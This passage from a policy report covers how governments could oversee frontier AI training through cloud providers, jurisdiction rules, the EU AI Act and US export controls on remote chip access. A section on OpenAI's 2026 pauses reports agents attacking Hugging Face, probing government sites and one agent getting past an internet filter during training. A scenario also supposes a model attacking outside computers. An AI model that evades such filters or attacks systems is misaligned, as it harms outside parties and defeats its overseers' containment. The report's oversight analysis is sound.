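Hawkins and colleagues say that the most relevant level depends on what a government wants. For overseeing training, territory and provider matter most, because the host country can reach the machines and the provider has the account records. Many governments have noticed that having a data centre on their territory does not give them authority over the provider. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that customers outside the United States now demand full operational control of their clouds and, in some cases, majority local ownership. They are trying to reduce a heavy dependence on American providers. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

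Host countries have had some choice in whose companies they admit. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) compared the locations of American and Chinese cloud data centres with data on trade, security ties and past conflicts. Countries that import more from one of the two powers host more of its companies' data centres. Countries with a history of conflict with a power are much less likely to host its companies, by more than the loss of trade would explain. The researchers interpret this as evidence more of deliberate choices by host governments than of pressure from the two powers. Correlations across countries can't establish motives, but they suggest that a government worried about foreign authority over its data centres can address this when deciding which companies to admit.

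### The CLOUD Act and its Chinese counterpart

The best-known law based on control over a provider is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. It arose from a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors got a warrant for them in 2013, but an appeals court ruled that the warrant did not apply to data abroad. Congress then changed the law to make providers hand over customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. A foreign company that does enough business in America to come under its courts may have the same duty.

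Storing data in Europe with an American provider therefore doesn't put it beyond the reach of American courts. In June 2025, according to the newsletter *Sovereign Compute*, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee protection from American authorities, even for data stored in France under an offering it marketed as sovereign.

The CLOUD Act is of limited use for overseeing AI. Authorities need a warrant, court order or subpoena, normally as part of a criminal investigation, and training a large model is not a crime. An agency could not use the Act just to find out who was training models above 10^26 FLOP. The Act also deals only with the disclosure of data, so it cannot be used to stop a training run. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider may have nothing to hand over except unreadable files and billing records.

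American intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues discuss alongside the CLOUD Act. They can compel American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. A foreign AI project could well interest them, but what they learned would be secret, and a civilian AI regulator might never see it.

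China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* interprets this duty as covering Chinese firms' operations abroad, while Lehdonvirta and colleagues say more cautiously that the law "is thought to have comparable effects" to American laws. The Chinese law does not require a court order for this cooperation, so outsiders have little evidence of how often the authorities have used it to get data from another country. A government that hosts a Huawei or Alibaba data centre does not know whether Beijing has ever obtained data stored there, but has to assume that it could.

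Choosing a domestic provider does not rule out foreign orders either. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) cites *King v. OVH*, in which Canadian police used a production order to demand data held in Europe by OVH, a French company that does business in Canada. The Center opposes excluding providers by nationality, and the case supports its argument by showing that a European company with customers around the world can receive orders from many courts. A provider that operates in only one country would be safer from foreign orders, but would be unlikely to have a frontier cluster.

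### Data embassies

Some host countries have agreed to give up part of their territorial authority over data embassies, which are sites where the host treats another state's data and machines roughly as it would treat an embassy. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement of this kind in 2017. Estonia runs much of its government online and borders Russia, so it wanted copies of its most important registers in a safe place abroad. It keeps them in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without Estonia's permission. The two governments wrote a separate treaty because diplomatic law did not clearly protect a room of rented servers.

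Saudi Arabia wants to apply the idea to commercial computing. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three arrangements. A foreign government could have its own data centre in the kingdom under its own law. A private operator could run one under foreign law, if the two governments agreed. Or a provider in Saudi Arabia could host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state, whose courts could issue orders about that data with help from the Saudi authorities.

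Estonia's data embassy holds backups, so its legal status hardly matters for AI. But if a large training cluster in Saudi Arabia had such status, Saudi officials might need a foreign government's consent to inspect it, and oversight would depend on how strict that government was. If developers could choose among several governments, some would presumably pick the most lenient, as shipowners do when they register ships under flags of convenience. The host country would keep some practical control because it could still cut the grid connection outside the site, but doing so would break its promise, and other governments with data centres there would notice.

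### The EU AI Act and models trained abroad

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, including through online access, wherever the developer is based or trains them. Before selling a model there, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documentation and gives it to the Commission on request. Developers who release their models openly don't need a representative unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

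Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a model developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The documentation must state the compute, time and energy used in training, so the Commission can learn the size of a training run in Texas without asking anyone there. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

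The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses information or access, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. These are serious threats to a company with tens of billions in revenue, even if it has no chips in Europe.

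The European Commission could do very little to a cluster abroad. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act contain no power to enter a building, inspect chips or copy a cloud provider's logs. A withdrawal order would take the model off sale in Europe but leave the cluster running. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will, so the Commission may learn of a run before training ends. But the Act excludes models still in research, so the Commission would have weak legal grounds for intervening in a run abroad. If the developer never offers the model in Europe and uses it only inside its own company elsewhere, the Commission may have no authority at all.

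Requests under Articles 91 and 92 go to the model's developer, not the company running the chips, wherever the chips are. Moving the cluster to Frankfurt would not change that, but it would allow German police and courts to enter the building under German law if they had grounds to. A localisation rule that brought training to Europe would therefore give more power to national authorities than to the Commission officials who specialise in AI models.

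### One training run, four governments

Suppose a developer from country A trains a model in country B, in a data centre run by a company from country C, and plans to sell the model in country D. Halfway through the run, an employee reports that the model has been attacking computers outside the data centre. All four governments want to know what happened, and some want the training stopped. Each has ordinary powers of investigation, and none has a treaty with the others.

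Country B, where the machines are, can act fastest. With a court order it can send in police, have the power cut and seize the servers. But it may be unable to read the disks, and the engineers who could explain them may be working remotely from Country A. The developer may also have saved a copy of the partly trained weights in another country, and could resume the run there if it found enough chips.

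C can order the operating company's headquarters to produce contracts, invoices and logs of how many chips the customer used and when. If its law allows, it can also make the company suspend the account. C can do both without sending anyone to B. But if B forbids disclosing such records to foreign authorities, the company has to break either B's law or C's.

The people who know most about the model are in A. A's government can question the researchers, demand the code, training plans and test results, forbid the company to continue the run, and prosecute its managers if it does. Such an order would also cover a copy of the run in any other country. But A can't check for itself that the machines in B have stopped, so it would have to ask B or C.

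D has the weakest position during training. Before the developer offers the model for sale, D can warn that it won't allow the developer to sell the model there, but this will matter only if the developer needs D's customers. Once the model is on offer, D can demand documents and tests, impose fines and ban the product, as can the European Commission if D is in the EU.

A localisation rule in D would do little to help. If D required companies to process its citizens' data at home, the developer would probably serve them from inference chips installed there. D could seize those chips or switch them off after the launch, but the training run in B would continue. The machines are already in B, so a data rule there would at most add some records to what B could seize. B could lose its authority over the site, however, if it granted the site data-embassy status under A's law, because B's police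 would then need A's permission to enter.

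## What can an authority learn about a large training run from cloud providers?

A cloud provider holds information about a training run that a government could otherwise get only from the developer. It has the customer's contract and payment details, counts the hours each chip is in use, and measures power and network traffic in its clusters. An authority can use these records to check whether, and roughly when, a customer had enough compute to pass a legal threshold. The records don't show what the model was trained to do or how it behaves.

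### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks and airlines. Banks verify their customers' identities and act to stop illicit payments, and airlines keep passenger records and refuse to carry some people. The paper describes four similar roles for cloud providers.

As a securer, the provider protects a model's weights and code from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update firmware and run firewalls, while customers are responsible for their own software and staff. Heim and colleagues think this is enough to keep out most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

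As a record keeper, the provider stores information about customers and their use of chips, and hands it over when the law requires. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out who trained a model and when. Providers already collect most of this information because they need it for billing and fixing faults.

A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. If a developer declares that it is training several small models and so has nothing to report, the provider can compare the declaration with its own measurements and pass any discrepancy to the regulator.

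A cloud provider acting as an enforcer limits or cuts off a customer's compute. For example, it might refuse to provide a large cluster until the customer proves it has told the government about the planned run. Closing an account is technically easy, and providers do it routinely. They cannot currently stop one dangerous model while letting the customer's other work continue unless they look at the customer's code or data.

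Heim and colleagues would apply the scheme only to customers with enough compute for frontier models, so it would cover few companies. They leave open whether providers would be willing to take part. A developer that rents a frontier cluster is among its provider's largest customers, and the provider may also own part of it or depend on it commercially. The paper mentions Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A provider in that position has a reason to overlook discrepancies unless the penalty for doing so is large.

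### What the provider can see

The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found from providers' privacy policies, public data and interviews.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, bank details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
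| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at the cost of a slower run |
| Single server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at the cost of a slower run |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Cloud providers' records are most reliable on hardware use and least reliable on who the customer is. A customer can hide behind a shell company, but the provider will still notice if it uses 30,000 chips. For customers who want this much compute, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Such checks would be far too expensive for millions of ordinary cloud accounts but are affordable for a few dozen very large ones.

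Providers don't normally look at code and training data, and their terms of service generally rule it out unless a customer agrees, a court compels them or the cluster needs repair. So they can't tell whether a customer is training a chatbot or a system for finding software vulnerabilities. Chips that let a customer prove selected facts about a job without revealing the rest might eventually narrow this gap, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use.

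### How large is a run above the threshold?

A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and working at 40% of that speed completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days.

If we assume that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run needs about 40 MW. Colossus, with 200,000 chips and 300 MW, has a similar ratio of 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Heim and colleagues give a higher number of chips, about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the same duration and utilisation give only 38,000 chips, so Heim and colleagues presumably assumed a slower chip or left a margin. Even 60,000 chips would need only 84 MW.

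Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites, at about 946 MW. A 40 MW run would use about 4% of that capacity. An official who knew only the site's total electricity use could easily miss such a run in the normal variation of the load. If the whole site were used for one run, with chips like those in the example, the run would pass 10^26 in a little over four days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes only 2,900 chips and 4 MW for 100 days, which a fairly ordinary data centre can supply.

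An authority therefore needs records for each customer. Heim and colleagues describe two methods of "compute accounting", or estimating the total compute a customer has used. The provider can start from the bill and multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation. Alternatively, it can measure the chips' activity using their built-in counters, memory traffic or power use. Measurement is more accurate, though power is only a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

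Either way, the result is an upper limit for any single training run. The bill for the example above would show about 70 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. At 40% of that speed, they would have performed 10^26. The bill would be the same whether those operations trained one model above the Californian threshold, trained ten models of 10^25 each, or answered customers' questions for months.

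### Telling training from other work

To identify a large training run, a provider has to work out what kind of job is running, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The simplest method is to look at what the customer ordered. Someone who rents tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a very fast network probably intends to train a large model. How the chips are used gives more evidence. In a typical large training run in 2024, the chips were about equally busy for weeks, data moved between servers in regular patterns, and little traffic went to the internet.

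In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told researchers that they often already collected such data to help their services run efficiently. Academic tests are encouraging, but only to a degree. A classifier trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips at MIT identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Other researchers achieved similar accuracy for other kinds of computing, sometimes from power use alone.

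An authority would be asking a different question, and in harder conditions. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few types of machine, and no customer was trying to deceive them. An error rate of 5% would also be too high if providers ran the classifier on every job. If ten of 1,000 large jobs were training runs that the customer should report, a classifier that was right 95% of the time on both reportable and other jobs would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so five out of six reports to the regulator would be wrong.

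Heim and colleagues propose using classification only as a check. The provider would first pick out the few customers with enough chips for a frontier run, verify their identity and ask them to declare what they are doing. It would then compare the declaration with the automatic classification and investigate further if the two did not match or the classification was uncertain. This seems workable with an honest customer, because a conversation can resolve a false alarm. A dishonest customer could disguise its training run, for instance by adding pointless internet traffic. This would probably slow the run, but a developer with a strong motive might accept that.

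### The American proposal of January 2024

The United States came closest to giving cloud providers these duties in a proposal by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), appeared on 29 January 2024 and followed from two presidential orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and keep records on them, as *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explains. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on foreigners who train very large models.

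The full text of the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The rule would have covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition included free trials and whole servers rented to a single customer. A company that sells only answers from its finished model would presumably fall outside it.

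Under § 7.302, every American provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would first establish whether a customer and its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are American, the provider would have no further duties for that account. It would collect foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they use to access the service. It would have to verify their identities before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used.

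Section 7.303 deals with foreign resellers, who rent chips from an American provider and rent them out again. Without it, a developer could avoid the checks by renting from a middleman in another country. The American provider would have to make sure that each reseller runs an equivalent programme, and give BIS a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct its faults, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

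Providers would certify their identification programmes every year, describing among other things the tools they use to detect large training runs (§ 7.304). BIS could assess their compliance and request audits (§ 7.305). A provider with a good system for preventing abuse could get an exemption from the identification programme, but it would still have to report training runs (§ 7.306).

Under § 7.307, the Commerce Department could forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries. This is enforcement in Heim and colleagues' sense, but for a narrow purpose. The department would first have to find that the person or country was involved in malicious cyber activity, and providers would then have at least 180 days to comply, by which time a 100-day run would be over. The proposal contained no power to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because the model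 might be dangerous.

The most important clause for AI oversight, § 7.308, would require a provider to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider would have to report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. Because proposed transactions also count, BIS could learn of a training run before it starts.

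The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, the measures protecting the weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years. The provider knows the chips and the dates from its own records. It would largely have to rely on the customer for information about the security measures and any plans to continue the training elsewhere.

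The proposal gives examples of who must report. An American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits must report once it has reason to believe the developer will use them for such a model. If an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on its own machines in a rented data hall, the company must report, but the hall's owner need not. The proposal doesn't set a threshold for the number of operations. BIS was to publish the technical conditions separately, and Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 operations.

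The maximum civil fine was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $140 million, so a provider that failed to report it could face a fine of up to $280 million. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, argued that the rule's definition of covered services had no "coherent and rational scope", and that providers could not tell from the text what an adequate identification programme would be. Others doubted that checking every foreign customer would stop hackers, and worried about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. These objections are stronger against the identification programme, which would apply to even the smallest foreign account, than against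 § 7.308, which would apply to very few customers.

### Where the proposal stands, and the rule of November 2026

The United States has apparently neither adopted nor formally withdrawn the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as "processing consultation" and records no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. His 2021 order still provides a basis for identifying foreign customers, but the training-report requirement in § 7.308 came from the revoked order. The Commerce Department would probably need a new order or legal argument before it could adopt that requirement. American cloud providers therefore have no duty under this proposal to tell the government about training runs.

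A later BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips in third countries, according to BIS's announcement (2026). BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. Providers abroad therefore had little reason under those rules to ask who was using their chips.

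A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of compute. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. A data centre's refusal to answer is a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before delivery.

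The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips, which draw about 1 MW. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule counts linked data centres together.

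But it produces little information about training. Suppliers have to find out who the customers are and where their parent companies are based, and mostly keep the answers in their own files. BIS will learn more from licence applications, including those of data centres that already serve such customers and have 90 days to get a licence. It will also receive monthly reports on the type and number of chips sent to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It could use these reports to estimate how much compute an American provider has added in Malaysia, but not to tell whether anyone there is training a model with 10^26 FLOP. A British or Indian developer could train one, and the customer checks would identify it only as a permitted customer.

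### What provider records leave out

The largest gap is developers that own their data centres. Google, Meta and xAI train on their own machines, so the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues would count such companies as providers, so that none could avoid oversight by calling its compute internal. That would give an authority records to inspect, but it would lose the independent source that was the main reason for asking providers.

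Executive Order 14110 had a different rule for owners, who had to report the existence and location of very large clusters. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 chips like those in the example. A cluster of 29,000 chips would have been well below the threshold but could still have completed a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. This duty also ended with the order.

A developer can also divide a run among several providers, none of which sees the total unless they or a regulator combine their records. Confidentiality makes this difficult, because detailed measurements of a cluster can reveal how a developer trains its models, and several of the largest providers develop competing models. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and release them only for a specific legal reason. They point out that privacy law is a smaller obstacle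 here than elsewhere, since the GDPR protects personal data much more strictly than company data.

The records are becoming harder to interpret because developers are changing how they build models. Much of reinforcement learning looks like inference to a provider. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training and 7 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, and 80% of the latter is used to generate answers. The total under California's law is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies. A provider that classified the generated answers as inference would count only 5.4 × 10^25, about half the threshold. If the model also practises using web tools during training, the cluster will no longer show the low internet traffic that is supposed to mark a training run.

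Ansari describes other ways to get a capable model without a large run, such as fine-tuning a smaller one or reusing parts of existing models. A modest model can also do much more once a company connects it to tools and a long-term memory. Customer checks help less here because inference involves a large number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, whereas a developer that rents a training cluster signs a long contract and is easy to identify.

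An authority could not learn from even a perfect record of compute whether a model deceives its users or attacks other computers. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ completely in this, depending on their data and on how the developer rewarded them. Somebody has to test the model to find out. An authority needs access from the developer to do that, and the European Commission can demand it under the AI Act.

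### The test case of OpenAI's pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI said several times that it had paused work on its most advanced models. An authority might well want to confirm such a pause, so these statements are a good test of how useful provider records are. Because no provider has published the relevant records, the following analysis covers what they could have shown.

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

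Suppose the work was running at Abilene, where Oracle rents chips to OpenAI. Oracle's bills would probably not have shown whether the chips were in use, since customers of this size usually reserve chips for long periods and pay for them even when they are idle. Its measurements of power and network traffic would have been more useful. If the chips had gone idle, power use would have dropped sharply and Oracle could have given the day and hour. But OpenAI had good reason to give expensive chips other work, such as serving customers or training other models. Oracle might then have seen a change in traffic patterns, or no clear change.

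Oracle could not have confirmed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning "aimed at deployment". Such training differs from other reinforcement learning in its purpose, and the two may look identical to the company that owns the chips. The delay of the largest run would have been easier to check. If OpenAI had told an authority which cluster it had set aside for that run, Oracle could have confirmed that no job occupied the whole cluster before 28 August. That would not have ruled out a run on another provider's chips.

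The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause of all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

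If the agent's queries passed through equipment that the provider monitored, the provider's network logs might show when the connections were made and where they went, which compute totals would not. An investigator could compare the logs with OpenAI's account and look for earlier connections that OpenAI had not mentioned. The logs would not show whether an agent or an engineer had made the connections, or why. For that, the investigator would need OpenAI's own records of what the agent had written and done.

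The provider could also have confirmed that a large job ended on or soon after 20 September. Checking whether the wider pause held is harder, because that depended on which models OpenAI was running and whether they could use tools. A provider that doesn't inspect the workload can't distinguish OpenAI's most capable model from an older one on the same chips. Low outbound traffic would fit a pause in using web tools, but some tools, such as a program that runs code, work entirely inside the cluster.

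None of the American rules described above would have given an official these records. The 2024 proposal exempts accounts whose customers and owners are all American. Even where foreign investors brought an account within its scope, it would require reports of planned training, but not of a run stopping. The rule of November 2026 came too late and concerns Chinese and other restricted customers. An official who wanted to check OpenAI's account against Oracle's logs would have needed a subpoena or court order obtained in some other investigation, or the two companies' permission.

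## How do limits on cloud access affect oversight?

A cloud provider has records only of the customers it accepts. When a developer rents 30,000 chips from Amazon or Microsoft, the provider keeps contracts, bills and measurements, which its home government can demand if it has the legal power. If a law bars the provider from serving the developer, the developer may give up on the training run, or it may go to a provider that reports to nobody or one in a rival state. Limits on cloud access can therefore reduce the number of large training runs and make the remaining ones harder to see. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether developers can find enough chips elsewhere.

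### Why renting a chip was not an export

American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time moves none of these, because the chip stays in the data centre while the customer sends instructions and gets results back.

BIS explained what this meant for cloud companies in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises. In 2009 it advised that a provider is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced on rented machines. In 2011 it advised that a provider needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data that customers keep on its servers. In 2014 it advised that using software online, without downloading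 it, is not an export of the software. Customers could still need a licence to take controlled technology abroad, but a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia generally needed none for the computing itself.

BIS now says that some of this renting has been illegal since October 2023, when its rules began barring companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now reads those words to include chips that stay in the third country and serve a Chinese customer remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a narrower reading, in which the 2023 rule applies if the Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's compute.

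The rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026 also treats a change of use as a transfer. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting its existing chips to a Chinese company and exceeds the rule's limit, BIS regards the chips as transferred within Malaysia, even though nobody has moved them. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of this, because BIS had itself argued for a new law to give it such powers. BIS's legal case is probably strongest for new shipments, which it can plainly refuse to license, and weakest for chips that a foreign company installed years ago.

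### The Remote Access Security Act

The law BIS wanted is the Remote Access Security Act. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under American export jurisdiction from a different location than the item's. The definition covers only access that is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

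The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and penalise, but it would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules specifying which chips, customers and countries are covered. The Commerce Department would have to inform two congressional committees about planned rules and their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

The Senate bill, S. 3519, is narrower, as *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains. IAPS is a think tank that supports the legislation.

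| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Any item under American export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Through what | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud services | Cloud infrastructure services, meaning rented servers, processors and storage |

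Even supporters have confused the House and Senate texts. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the definition covered people from the four countries, which is true only of the Senate text. Under the House text, BIS could regulate a Kenyan university's use of a chip in Virginia if the Secretary found a serious enough risk.

The Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure covers services where customers rent machines and install their own software. It leaves out managed platforms, where the provider also supplies the training software and the customer brings mainly data and settings. IAPS wants the Senate to add these platforms, because a restricted company could train a model on one just as well. Leaving them out seems odd for oversight, since a provider that runs the training software probably sees more of the work than one that only rents out machines.

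The House text appears to cover finished software used online, including AI models. IAPS notes that this could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American models, which it may have lacked when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. That order relied on rules about military and intelligence users, and IAPS could not tell whether the order legally covered online use.

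The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced S. 3519 in December 2025, and it went to the Senate banking committee. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November 2026, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) suggested in July that Congress might pass it as part of the annual defence bill.

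### The case for restricting access

Members of Congress mostly argued that the rules for buying chips and for using them remotely should be consistent. Michael Lawler, the bill's author, told the House that controls on shipping chips achieve little if a Chinese company can use the same chips over the internet. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three co-signatories gave the example of Tencent, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips but reportedly gained access to 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. If each chip can perform up to 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, 15,000 of them would pass 10^26 FLOP in 77 days.

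IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total advanced compute in 2026 by about 60%. That implies China would have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rentals. A ban that stopped every rental would cut China's total by about 38%, a serious loss, but the remaining chips would in principle be enough for dozens of runs of 10^26 FLOP. A large Chinese developer could probably still get a cluster by outbidding smaller firms at home, where no outside authority could see its records.

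That is the main objection to the Act on oversight grounds. Datasection is in a country allied with the United States and would have records of how many chips Tencent used and when. A data centre in China would have the same kind of records, but Chinese law would determine who could read them.

Supporters of limits can reply that records don't help if nobody asks for them. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats in the House debate, said there were no clear or consistent safeguards against remote use after the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Datasection had to tell American officials what Tencent was training. So the choice in early 2026 was between a ban and an open market with very little reporting, where an authority had only a chance of finding out later what was being trained.

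### The case against

The most concrete complaint about limits on cloud access is the cost of compliance. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that cloud companies have built their compliance work over nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advise them to prepare by screening customers, checking where users connect from and keeping audit logs. But these steps would produce largely the records that oversight needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also expects the Act to require more know-your-customer checks. Providers may reasonably dislike paying for these checks, but the checks would help an authority that wants to know who rents large clusters.

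Legal uncertainty is a better argument, at least against the House text. Latham & Watkins note that BIS could use the House text to control a few AI chips or a wide range of other technology, and a company that signs a five-year contract cannot know which. But companies already face uncertainty under the November rule, whose statutory basis lawyers dispute. A statute would settle whether BIS may license remote access, and under the Senate text, customers outside the four countries would know that the Act does not apply to them.

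Opponents also fear that American companies would lose business to foreign ones. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* predicts that the Act would hinder adversaries but also limit innovation in the United States. SIA (2025), the trade association of the American chip industry, which has an interest in selling more chips, made a similar complaint about the Diffusion Rule. It objected that worldwide licensing would affect mainstream products regardless of cluster size.

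Moving to a foreign provider would help a Chinese customer only if that provider were outside the American rules. The November rule applies wherever the chips are used, so a British or Emirati data centre that uses Nvidia processors needs a licence to serve the same customers as an American one. To avoid the rule, the customer has to find non-American chips, and Huawei makes far too few to replace Nvidia's. Few customers should therefore leave for now, but more will if Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough for a provider in Malaysia to buy them instead.

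### One customer under a ban, a licence and a reporting duty

Suppose a developer headquartered in Shanghai wants to rent 30,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia for 100 days. With chips like those in the earlier examples, that is enough for a run slightly above 10^26 FLOP. It is also about 40 times the November rule's limit.

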